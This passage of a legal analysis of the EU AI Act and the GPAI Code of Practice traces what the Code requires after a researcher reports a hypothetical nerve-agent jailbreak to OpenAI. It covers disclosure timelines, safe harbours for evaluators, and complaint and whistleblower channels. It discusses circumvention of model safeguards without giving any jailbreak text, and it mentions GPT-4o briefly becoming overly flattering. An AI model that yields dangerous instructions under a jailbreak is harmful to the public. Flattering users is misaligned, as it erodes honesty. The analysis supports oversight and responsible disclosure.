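The Act separates security from safety less sharply than the Code does. *Recital 115* includes "circumvention of safety measures", which covers jailbreaks, among the matters that cybersecurity protection should consider, alongside leaks and model theft. Samwald and colleagues put jailbreaks under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations. Measure 5.1 requires these mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, but it has no counterpart to the secure inbox. So the Code requires signatories to make it easy to report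 security gaps in their networks, but only suggests a channel for reporting flaws in a model's behaviour. The recital is a reasonable argument for reading the security channels more broadly, to include jailbreaks, although the wording of Commitment 6 is against it.

The duty has exemptions even for security issues. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and it stops applying once the developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. This makes sense for theft, because there is little point in guarding weights that are already public or are inferior to public ones. But the exemption covers the whole commitment, including the inbox and the bounties. It will matter most to companies that publish all their models or are well behind the leaders. A company with one unreleased frontier model would still need a channel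 for that model, and would probably use the same inbox for everything.

### When a flaw forces a new look at the risks

If the jailbreak is neither a serious incident nor a security issue, its main effect under the Code is that the company may have to re-examine its Safety and Security Framework or its Model Report. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risks across its models, and the Model Report applies this to a particular model.

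Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include weakened safeguards and near misses, and the first fits the researcher's jailbreak better. A company could object that her discovery hasn't made the safeguard any less effective, since the same text would have worked on the day of release. That objection is weaker once other people know the text. It is weaker still because the Code offers these only as examples, and the broader test is whether the company still has good reason to trust its own risk management.

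Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. One example is a development that suggests the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate", such as the discovery that a safeguard was always weaker than the company thought.

Another example depends on what the company itself wrote. When it first explains why a model's risks are acceptable, it must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Suppose OpenAI wrote in its Model Report that the risk of chemical attacks was acceptable because no known jailbreak got past its filters for questions about nerve agents, and listed the discovery of such a jailbreak as one of those conditions. The researcher's email would then be a direct trigger. If OpenAI had listed only a broad loss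 of confidence in the safeguards, it would be much easier to dispute whether the email was a trigger.

This list also includes near misses involving "the model or a similar model". The similar model can belong to another company and need not carry systemic risk. If "near miss" is read broadly, a jailbreak of Meta's model could therefore give OpenAI a reason to update its own report. A narrower reading would require an actual episode first. Under either reading, a company would probably say that a minor near miss doesn't materially undermine anything.

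An update requires a full new risk assessment under Measure 1.2, in which the signatory identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks again and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must introduce further safeguards and repeat the process. Under Appendix 3.3, its evaluations must also consider how far its safeguards "are or have been circumvented", so a company that knows of the researcher's jailbreak can hardly leave it out.

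The update "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of the grounds for it. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A disputed flaw could therefore take a long time to appear in any document the regulator receives.

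A company would be more likely to consider a finding if the AI Office passed it on. Measure 2.1 requires signatories, when identifying risks, to take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The measure does not list independent researchers as a source, although it also covers whatever a company has learned through its own monitoring.

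### What an incident report tells the AI Office

Flaws can also reach the AI Office through reports on serious incidents. Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must provide to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. the available material on the model's involvement
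6. what the company has done or intends to do about it
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do
8. an analysis of the root cause, with the model's outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed
9. connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report. The root-cause analysis and the patterns can follow in later updates or the final report. The final report is due only after the company has "resolved" the incident, meaning it has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible and deal with the related systemic risks. If the investigation takes six months, the AI Office may wait that long for a complete account of a jailbreak that contributed to a death.

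Near misses appear only in item 9, and only if they are connected with a serious incident. A signatory that recorded forty near misses in a year but no serious incident would not have to file an incident report. It might still have to mention some of them in an updated Framework or Model Report. Both must contain a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the document, and the company must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming an update. The company does not have to share a Framework assessment that leads to no changes unless the AI Office asks for it.

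On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for incident reports on models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow the Code's commitment on incidents. The Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

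The template probably has no field for who discovered the problem. The law firm act legal's list of the information providers must report matches the nine items in Measure 9.2. None of them covers who found the flaw, how the company learned of it or whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. A company could mention a warning in the chain of events, or include a researcher's paper in the available material, but no item clearly requires it to. Officials might therefore be unable to tell from these reports how many of the incidents an outsider had foreseen.

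act legal also remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's separate template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have one. It also asks for the date on which the incident was detected and, separately, the date on which the manufacturer became aware that it was reportable. A gap of several months between those dates would at least prompt a regulator to ask what happened in the meantime.

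### One email, step by step

Suppose the researcher emails OpenAI the text of her jailbreak in October. She shows that it gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and says she knows of no misuse. The Code would require OpenAI, as a signatory, to do the following.

| Step | Must | May | Need not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the email | Nothing | Reply the same day | Reply at all |
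| Triage | Take the finding into account if it is relevant to a systemic risk | Reproduce the jailbreak and ask her for details | Follow a set procedure or timetable |
| Look for misuse | Consider past circumvention of its safeguards once a full assessment is due | Search its logs at once | Search them merely because she wrote |
| Fix the flaw | Bring the risk back to an acceptable level if it no longer is | Fix it even if the risk is acceptable | Fix it by a fixed date |
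| Tell the AI Office | Provide any confirmed update to its Framework or Model Report | Inform officials earlier | File an incident report or name her |
| Answer the researcher | Nothing | Explain what it did, credit her or pay her | Tell her the outcome |
| Warn other companies | Nothing | Share the flaw with competitors and customers | Warn either of them |
| Publish | Publish summaries of its updated documents, if systemic risk makes this necessary | Publish an account of the jailbreak | Disclose technical details |

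A company's duties are least certain at triage. No measure explicitly requires it to read outsiders' emails. But Measure 3.5 obliges OpenAI to gather information relevant to its model's risks, and it would be hard to call its monitoring appropriate if staff deleted, without reading it, a report containing a working recipe for a nerve agent. Once staff have read the report and reproduced the result, OpenAI has the "reasonable grounds" on which Measures 1.3 and 7.6 depend. If the reported prompt produced only obscene poems, OpenAI could close the case without breaking any commitment in the safety chapter.

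The duty to fix the flaw also depends on its severity. Safeguards must be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the word "including" makes robustness a minimum requirement. If users could reliably get instructions for making a nerve agent from an OpenAI model, its safeguards would probably fail that requirement, and OpenAI would have to strengthen them or, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI might reasonably decide that the risk is acceptable if a trick works once in a thousand attempts and yields only what any chemistry textbook contains. Under the Code, the company makes that judgement first, but the AI Office can challenge it.

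OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, as an emergency measure, it can quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict what it does, and that it had done so after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. A lasting fix could take longer, because a filter that blocks the researcher's exact text may miss a paraphrase. The Code sets no deadline for either.

Warning other companies is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers exploitable flaws relevant to national security and public safety, including chemical weapons, so OpenAI could use it to warn Meta. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with others in the industry. xAI might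 therefore not hear of the flaw unless the researcher writes to it too. The safety chapter also doesn't require OpenAI to tell the firms that build products on its model.

She could publish the finding herself. Under its disclosure procedure, the company may ask external evaluators to wait, normally for no more than 30 business days, but she isn't one of them. xAI and Meta could also learn of the jailbreak from the publication. xAI has the same duties as OpenAI under the Code, but Meta does not.

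If someone used the text to poison people in November, and the victims died or suffered serious harm, OpenAI would have to send the AI Office an initial incident report. OpenAI could probably complete all seven items in the report without mentioning that the researcher had warned it in October.

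## Which researchers are protected from retaliation?

The researcher who warned OpenAI could face retaliation from the company, such as a closed account or a lawyer's letter. Chatbot companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, and she had to do so to find her jailbreak.

The Code deals with retaliation in one clause of its safety chapter, Measure 3.5 on post-market monitoring (Samwald et al.). Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" for their testing or for publishing their findings. Lawyers call this kind of promise a safe harbour. OpenAI and xAI have made it by signing the chapter, but Meta has not.

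The Code doesn't define retaliation. Legal retaliation presumably includes a lawsuit or the threat of one, and technical retaliation includes banning an account or slowing it down until it is useless. Neither term clearly covers a company that cancels a research grant or refuses to work with an evaluator again. The chapter's wording is broader where it lists signs of a healthy company culture, one of which is not retaliating "in any form" against people who tell the authorities about risks they learned of through their work for the company.

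Automated bans are harder to classify. Suppose a filter suspends an evaluator's account after her fiftieth question about nerve agents, before any employee has reviewed the account. Her testing caused the suspension, but "retaliation" suggests that somebody meant to punish her. The company could call the suspension a mistake and restore her account. If it refused after she explained that she was testing the model, the refusal would look much more like retaliation.

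### The five conditions

The promise applies only "as long as" the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. **Availability.** They must not intentionally disrupt access to the model, unless the company has expressly permitted it. A few hundred prompts are fine, but an evaluator who wants to flood the servers to see whether the filters fail under load has to ask first.
2. **User data.** They must not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they may collect only what is necessary, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as the law allows. The strangers' medical details that a model reveals from its training set may not be "user data" at all, although data protection law still applies to them.
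3. **Public safety.** They must not intentionally do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public. This can hardly rule out asking a model about nerve agents, since evaluators need to test exactly that. It would rule out following the recipe. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack.
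4. **Threats.** They must not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the value chain. "Pay me €50,000 or I publish" is a threat. Disclosure under "pre-agreed policies and timelines" does not count as one, so an evaluator may tell the company when she will publish under its procedure.
5. **Disclosure.** They must follow the company's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

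The conditions on threats and disclosure do not contain the word "intentionally", so an evaluator who overlooks a step in the disclosure procedure might lose her protection, even though one who accidentally crashes a server keeps it.

The disclosure condition also gives the company some control over its promise not to retaliate, because the company writes the procedure that evaluators must follow. It could require a particular form or an encrypted channel. The Code's only requirement for the procedure's contents is a limit on how long the company can delay publication. A signatory with no public procedure would struggle to argue that an evaluator had failed to follow one.

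### Thirty business days

The company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days from the date on which it "is made aware of the findings". That is six weeks if there are no public holidays. If an evaluator emails her findings on Monday 5 October 2026, the thirtieth business day after that is Monday 16 November, and she can publish on Tuesday 17 November.

The Code doesn't specify whose public holidays count. Two US federal holidays fall within those six weeks, on 12 October and 11 November, so a Californian company could argue that its period ends on 18 November. Findings sent on 1 December could be published after 12 January, or after 14 January if Christmas Day and New Year's Day are excluded. A cautious evaluator can avoid the argument by waiting a few more days.

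The period doesn't depend on when the company replies. If a researcher's email sits unread for three weeks, the company has used up half its time. Each company has its own period, which matters for a jailbreak that works on several models. An evaluator who told OpenAI on 5 October and xAI on 26 October might have to wait until after 7 December to satisfy xAI's procedure. She would do better to write to both on the same day.

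Six weeks is short by the standards of computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix them.

The Code allows a longer delay where it is "exceptionally necessary", for example if disclosing the findings would materially increase the systemic risk. A working jailbreak for nerve-agent instructions would probably qualify, because publishing it before the company has fixed the flaw would let anyone use it. The Code does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary or how long it can last, so the limit gives evaluators less certainty about when they can publish their most dangerous findings.

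An evaluator could still say publicly that the jailbreak exists, how often it works and when she reported it, without publishing its text. The company would usually find it hard to argue that those facts alone make a chemical attack materially more likely.

### Access before and after release

Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators and must also give them access to the model. Each kind of access would help assess a finding like the researcher's. With the most capable version on the market, she can check whether the jailbreak works on what the public uses. The model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, may show whether it recognised the request as dangerous before it complied. The version with the fewest safeguards shows what the model can do once its safeguards have failed. If even that version produces a useless recipe, the jailbreak matters much less.

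A company can set different selection criteria, numbers of evaluators and security measures for each kind of access. It might give fifty evaluators access to the version on the market and only three access to the version without safeguards. It can provide access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters.

The evaluators' access must be "adequate", which the glossary does not define. Charnock and colleagues say the Code's standard of "appropriate" access is also unclear in practice, and propose three levels to clarify it. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and read its outputs, and they get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can inspect the model's internal workings, retrain it for their tests and see comprehensive information about it.

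Appendix 3.5 has separate rules for the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it releases a model. Here the signatory must bring in "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators, who need:

- significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security protocols
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it

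Measure 3.5 doesn't impose these qualifications on evaluators who test a model after release. It only requires the company to publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". A doctoral student without formal security protocols would be ineligible before release but could be eligible afterward if the company's criteria allow it.

Evaluators must also have enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

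A company that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a shortage of qualified assessors may limit how well this requirement works in practice.

Both duties to involve evaluators have an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. To qualify for the exemption, the new model must not:

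- create a materially different risk scenario
- score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- have any known difference that would foreseeably increase the risk to a material degree

The exemption applies separately to each risk. A company could have to give evaluators access to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but not whether it can help with chemical weapons. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might be exempt for every risk, and then the company would not have to select any evaluators for it.

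An outside researcher's jailbreak could end the exemption. If it gave a company reasonable grounds to believe that a reference model's risks were unacceptable, that model would no longer qualify as a reference model. The company would then have six months to find another one or apply the Code in full to the models that had relied on the original.

### Must the company have chosen you?

Our researcher is independent of OpenAI, but she never applied to be one of its evaluators. Whether she is protected depends on whether "the independent external evaluators" means only the people a signatory has selected, or anyone independent who meets the five conditions.

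The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code by its ordinary wording, surrounding text and purpose. The same approach is useful here.

The wording mostly supports the narrow reading, in which the promise covers only selected evaluators. The word "the" naturally refers back to the people who receive access earlier in the measure. The condition on public safety mentions "their access", and the company assesses "applications", which an uninvited researcher has not submitted.

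The glossary gives the narrow reading some unexpected support. It defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, who is otherwise free from its control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". In the Code, a list after "including" is a minimum. Taken literally, an independent evaluator therefore needs contractual safeguards, and a stranger with an ordinary account probably has none. (One could answer that a person with no relationship to the company has nothing to safeguard.)

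The surrounding text supports the same reading. Measure 3.5 mentions "independent researchers" among its optional monitoring methods, and other provisions use "third parties" for outsiders in general. Samwald and colleagues therefore had terms for a wider group but did not use them in the promise.

There is still a reasonable case for the broad reading, which also protects researchers the company didn't select. Apart from the contractual safeguards, the glossary's definition is about independence and doesn't mention selection. The measure describes signatories "selecting independent external evaluators", which suggests that people can be evaluators before a company selects them. A company may also provide access by publishing a model's parameters, which lets anyone download and test the model. Finally, the disclosure procedure must be public, which would seem unnecessary if it were only for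 a handful of selected evaluators, since the company could send it to them directly.

The Code's call for a purposive interpretation also supports protecting uninvited researchers, because they can find a dangerous jailbreak just as well as selected ones but may not report it if they fear a lawsuit. However, the European Commission describes the Code as guidance that does not extend providers' existing obligations, which is a reason to read the protection as covering only selected researchers.

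The narrow reading is stronger, but it leaves out evaluators who test a model before release. The promise appears only in the measure on monitoring after release, and Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent, so these evaluators, who may find the most sensitive problems, would have to rely on their contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers retain "substantial contractual leverage" over the terms of evaluations. A sensible compromise would be to protect everyone to whom a signatory has given an evaluator's access, before or after release.

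| Who tests a signatory's model? | Protected on the narrow reading? | Protected on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator selected for access after release | Yes | Yes |
| An independent evaluator hired to test before release | Doubtful | Yes |
| A researcher whose application the company rejected | No | Yes |
| A researcher who used an ordinary account and never applied | No | Yes |
| A researcher who downloaded published parameters | Unclear | Yes |
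| A laboratory that depends on the company's funding | No | No |

Every "yes" applies only if the person meets the five conditions. The last row may exclude more people than it seems to, because many academics receive money or computing credits from AI companies and the Code doesn't define how much support counts as financial dependence. Free access alone can't disqualify anyone, because the Code requires it.

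The AI Office does not appear to have ruled publicly on which researchers are protected from retaliation. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of "organisations external to GPAI model providers", particularly where providers engage with them. The AI Office later presented a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The focus on organisations that work with providers fits the narrow reading, but a workshop on qualifications does not determine who is protected. CADE's summary of the AI Office's July meeting with signatories on monitoring mentions neither evaluators nor retaliation.

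Among outside experts, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators "could have appropriate protection from legal liability" for testing within an agreed scope and reporting through an agreed process. That proposal also presupposes an agreement with the company. (Some academics have argued for a much wider safe harbour.)

The European Commission has noted that the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and one sentence of guidance could settle whether the promise covers researchers who have not applied. Until then, a researcher who has not applied should assume that it does not cover her. Applying after finding a jailbreak might not help either, because the company could say that it only promised not to retaliate for testing she did as its evaluator.

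### Testing without protection

An account ban is the most likely penalty for most uninvited researchers. If OpenAI closed the researcher's account for breaking its terms of service, she could no longer reproduce her results or check whether a fix worked. OpenAI could also sue her for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that a few hundred prompts had caused it much financial loss.

Criminal law is a smaller risk for an ordinary jailbreak. EU Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally access a system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The researcher had a right to use the chatbot and did so through her own account. The model's safeguards restrict what it will answer rather than who may enter the system, though a prosecutor could still argue that they are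 a security measure. According to a recital to the directive, a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings.

The risk increases as a finding gets closer to conventional hacking. If she persuaded an AI agent to open another customer's files, she would be accessing data without permission. The open folder of model weights is a less clear case because there was no security measure to infringe, but the directive sets only minimum rules, and national offences can be broader. Some countries have become more lenient. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who search for vulnerabilities without permission, on strict conditions that include reporting them to the national cybersecurity centre.

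Trade-secret law is unlikely to matter for a prompt that only makes a model answer a forbidden question. It might matter if the prompt extracted the company's hidden instructions to the model, or if the researcher copied unpublished weights. EU Directive 2016/943 protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Testing a publicly available product is generally a lawful way to learn such a secret, although a contractual ban on reverse engineering could weaken that defence. The directive also makes an exception for revealing misconduct or wrongdoing in the public interest, but a company with a flawed model has not necessarily done anything wrong.

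Even a selected evaluator remains subject to criminal law. Someone who tests whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images could commit an offence if it does, and the company cannot waive that liability. The company's permission can protect the evaluator under computer-misuse law, because access that the system's owner has authorised is normally not "without right".

### Could a researcher enforce the promise?

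Suppose OpenAI had selected the researcher as an evaluator. She meets all five conditions and publishes on 17 November, and by the next morning OpenAI has closed her account. OpenAI has broken its commitment under the Code, but she probably could not force it to reopen the account.

The Code has no complaints procedure for evaluators and gives them no right to compensation. Article 55 of the Act does not mention retaliation, so the Commission couldn't fine OpenAI simply for closing her account. The Commission does monitor whether signatories follow the Code, and its requests for information in August already covered external evaluations. It could, at its discretion, ask OpenAI which evaluators had lost access and why. That might persuade OpenAI to restore her account, because a poor answer would make its claim to follow the Code less credible.

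In court, she could argue that OpenAI had made a binding promise to its evaluators. The European Commission asks that the Code's signature form come from someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider". But OpenAI sent that form to the AI Office, not to her, and national contract laws differ on when an outsider can rely on a promise made to someone else. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time, which might leave evaluators unsure whether the promise still covers work they have already begun.

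An outside evaluator would be much better protected if her access agreement repeated the company's promise not to retaliate, because she could then sue for breach of contract. A public policy on the company's website might protect her in a similar way, depending on its wording and the applicable law. If she has any bargaining power, she should ask for the clause in writing before she starts testing.

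If OpenAI sued her over the testing, she could still defend herself by citing its commitment under the Code as evidence that it had permitted her work, and a court might be reluctant to let the company break that commitment. An uninvited researcher could try the same defence, but she would first have to persuade the court to accept the broad reading.

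## Can a researcher report directly to the AI Office?

OpenAI might never mention the researcher's warning to the AI Office, so she may want to report it there herself. The Commission runs three channels for people who suspect a breach of the Act: a complaint tool for the public, a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a whistleblower tool for insiders.

The flaw she found is not necessarily a breach. A complaint alleges that someone broke the law, while a flaw report only has to describe what is wrong with a model. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't require a model that nobody can trick. To turn her jailbreak into a complaint, she would have to argue that OpenAI tested its model badly or that its safeguards were inadequate. The best evidence for that is in documents she can't see, such as the full Model Report.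 She would have a stronger case if she had warned OpenAI in October and the same text still worked in March.

| | Complaint tool | Downstream providers' channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model | People with a professional connection to a provider |
| Does it cover the model duties in Articles 53 to 55? | No | Yes | Yes |
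| Is it anonymous? | No | No | Yes, if the person wishes |
| What follow-up does it promise? | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the remit | Confirmation within 7 working days, a decision on competence within 14, feedback within 3 months (exceptionally 6) |
| Can she use it for a nerve-agent jailbreak? | No | Not unless she is a downstream provider | No |

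### The public complaint tool

The European Commission says the AI Act Complaint Tool is open to "individuals and organisations". Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complainants need no professional connection to the company. But the Commission does not accept complaints through this tool "about infringements of Article 53 to 55 of the AI Act", which set out the duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. The researcher may use the tool, but not to complain that OpenAI has mismanaged its model's risks.

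The tool is for complaints about AI *systems* that the AI Office alone supervises. These include all four chatbots in our example, because each company built both its chatbot and the model behind it. They also include systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

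She could therefore complain about a chatbot if it broke one of the Act's rules for systems, but it is hard to find a rule that covers help with nerve agents. For ordinary chatbots, the Act mainly requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to mark generated content. The new ban on sexual deepfakes takes effect in December 2026. If she then found a text that reliably made a chatbot undress photographs of real people, she could argue that the provider had infringed the ban. The complaint tool should accept that complaint, which would give the public an official way to report jailbreaks for sexual deepfakes, though still not for chemical weapons.

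A researcher would have to give her name and contact details, describe the alleged infringement in detail and state the country where the incident occurred. The country is awkward to specify if nobody has exploited the flaw. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially and may refer them to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

The Commission's instructions for the tool exclude model duties, but the wording of Article 85 does not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 85*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act may complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", which is usually a national body. The Institute suggests that this could be the authority in the complainant's country, even if the complaint is about a model. If so, a researcher in Dublin could complain to an Irish authority, which would have to take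 her complaint into account and could ask the Commission to use its powers.

The weakness in this reading is that only the Commission can enforce the model duties. A national authority may ask the Commission to act only where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. An authority already investigating a hiring tool built on OpenAI's model could easily meet that condition, but one that had received only a jailbreak report would struggle to. The institute itself notes that its interpretation has not yet been confirmed in practice.

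### The channel for downstream providers

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a right to complain about alleged breaches of the model duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from anyone who, "as a downstream provider", considers that a model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. Under the article, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must also identify the provisions concerned and a point of contact at the model's provider.

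The complainant must sign the form and sends it by email. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused company can access the file to defend itself. A small firm that depends on OpenAI's model would therefore have to put its own name on a complaint against OpenAI.

A researcher might qualify as a downstream provider by building something as simple as a website, made in a weekend, that uses OpenAI's model to summarise chemistry papers. The Act's definition of a downstream provider, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, covers anyone who provides an AI system "which integrates an AI model". It sets no minimum number of users or amount of revenue, and someone who offers a system for free can still be a provider.

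The researcher needs to offer or use the website for a real purpose. The Act covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", in the words of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so she might not need customers. But the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A program that only tests jailbreaks would probably fall under that exemption, and then she would not be a downstream provider.

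The AI Office could also object that she built the website just to gain the right to complain. EU courts do not let people rely on EU rules abusively, including by artificially creating the conditions for an advantage. She could answer that Article 89(2) exists to bring infringements to the Commission's attention, and that her complaint does so. Her website would probably qualify if students use it, but might not if she put it online the day before complaining. Either way, she would take on a provider's duties for the website and would still have to allege a breach.

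It might be easier to find a company that already qualifies, such as the Danish start-up with the pharmacy chatbot. As the Future of Life Institute notes, downstream providers receive technical documentation from the model's provider, so the start-up could compare the researcher's results with what OpenAI had told it about the model. It has good reason to care about weak safeguards, because its own customers could exploit them. But it might not want to risk its relationship with OpenAI over a stranger's finding.

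### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, the tool is for "individuals who are professionally connected to providers" of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples.

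The AI Office's whistleblowing tool is by far the best of the three channels for the person reporting. She can stay anonymous, follow the progress of her report and answer questions through a secure inbox. People who work outside the EU can also use the tool. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need her consent before sharing her identity with anyone else, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and advised the AI Office on the tool's policies.

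The tool also accepts the widest range of information. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in addition to possible breaches of the Act. An OpenAI engineer who knew about the nerve-agent jailbreak could report it without working out which article the company had infringed. Such a report comes close to a flaw report, but the university researcher lacks the required professional connection to OpenAI. She could try the tool anyway, since staff can hardly check an anonymous person's background, but she would have to hide her position or expect them to tell her she was ineligible.

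### Who has a whistleblower's legal protection?

The tool keeps a person's identity secret, but someone whom the company identifies anyway needs legal protection. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's general whistleblowing law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act itself since 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, insiders had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their reports also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

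According to Koivula and Koch's guide for the Future of Life Institute, the directive bans dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and damage to a person's reputation in response to a report. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that the punishment had nothing to do with it. The person who reported doesn't have to be right about the breach, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and showed a breach.

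So the directive protects a narrower range of reports than the tool accepts. An insider who describes a jailbreak but doesn't believe anyone has broken the law may have no legal protection, even though the Commission welcomes the information. She would be wise to explain why she thinks the flaw may also breach Article 55. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models a company uses only internally.

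The directive applies to people who learned of a breach in a work-related context, including current and former employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, subcontractors and suppliers. Our researcher found the jailbreak through her job at the university, but the directive's definition also requires that she could suffer retaliation within that work, and she doesn't work for OpenAI. According to one of the directive's recitals, ordinary complainants and bystanders don't need this protection because they don't depend on the company for work. The question would be harder if OpenAI funded her laboratory and the university dismissed her to keep the money.

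A tester whom OpenAI has hired under a contract qualifies much more easily. She can use the tool because she is a contractor and learned of the flaw through her work for the company. But Koivula and Koch say the directive protects her only if EU law governs the professional relationship. A tester in Berlin with a German contract meets that condition, but one in California with a Californian contract doesn't, although she can still use the tool.

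Bug bounty participants fall between contractors and ordinary users. Someone who earns her living from AI companies' bounties is much like a self-employed contractor, and a programme that sets a scope for testing and promises payment gives her a reasonable claim to a professional connection. A student who once sent in a jailbreak and received nothing looks more like an ordinary user. Both could have trouble relying on the directive if the programme's terms specify Californian law. According to AIWI, the AI Office also advises on whether the tool is the right channel, so a participant could ask anonymously before sending any details.

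The Code helps a little, because its broader wording on retaliation, in Measure 8.3, covers people who learned of a risk through their work for the signatory. That includes a contracted tester, whichever country's law governs her contract, and possibly a bounty participant, but not the university researcher. Even for the tester, this commitment is weaker than the promise to external evaluators in Measure 3.5, because it is only a sign by which to judge a company's culture.

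The directive is also stricter than the Code about publication. A whistleblower who reports a breach and then goes public generally keeps her protection only if nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An evaluator under the Code can normally publish after 30 business days. The directive allows immediate publication when the public is in imminent danger, but publishing the text of a nerve-agent jailbreak would make that danger worse.

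### Could the scientific panel raise the alarm?

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model's risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It does not have to allege a breach of the Act or show that harm has occurred. A jailbreak that gets three of the most capable models to explain how to make a nerve agent could well meet this test.

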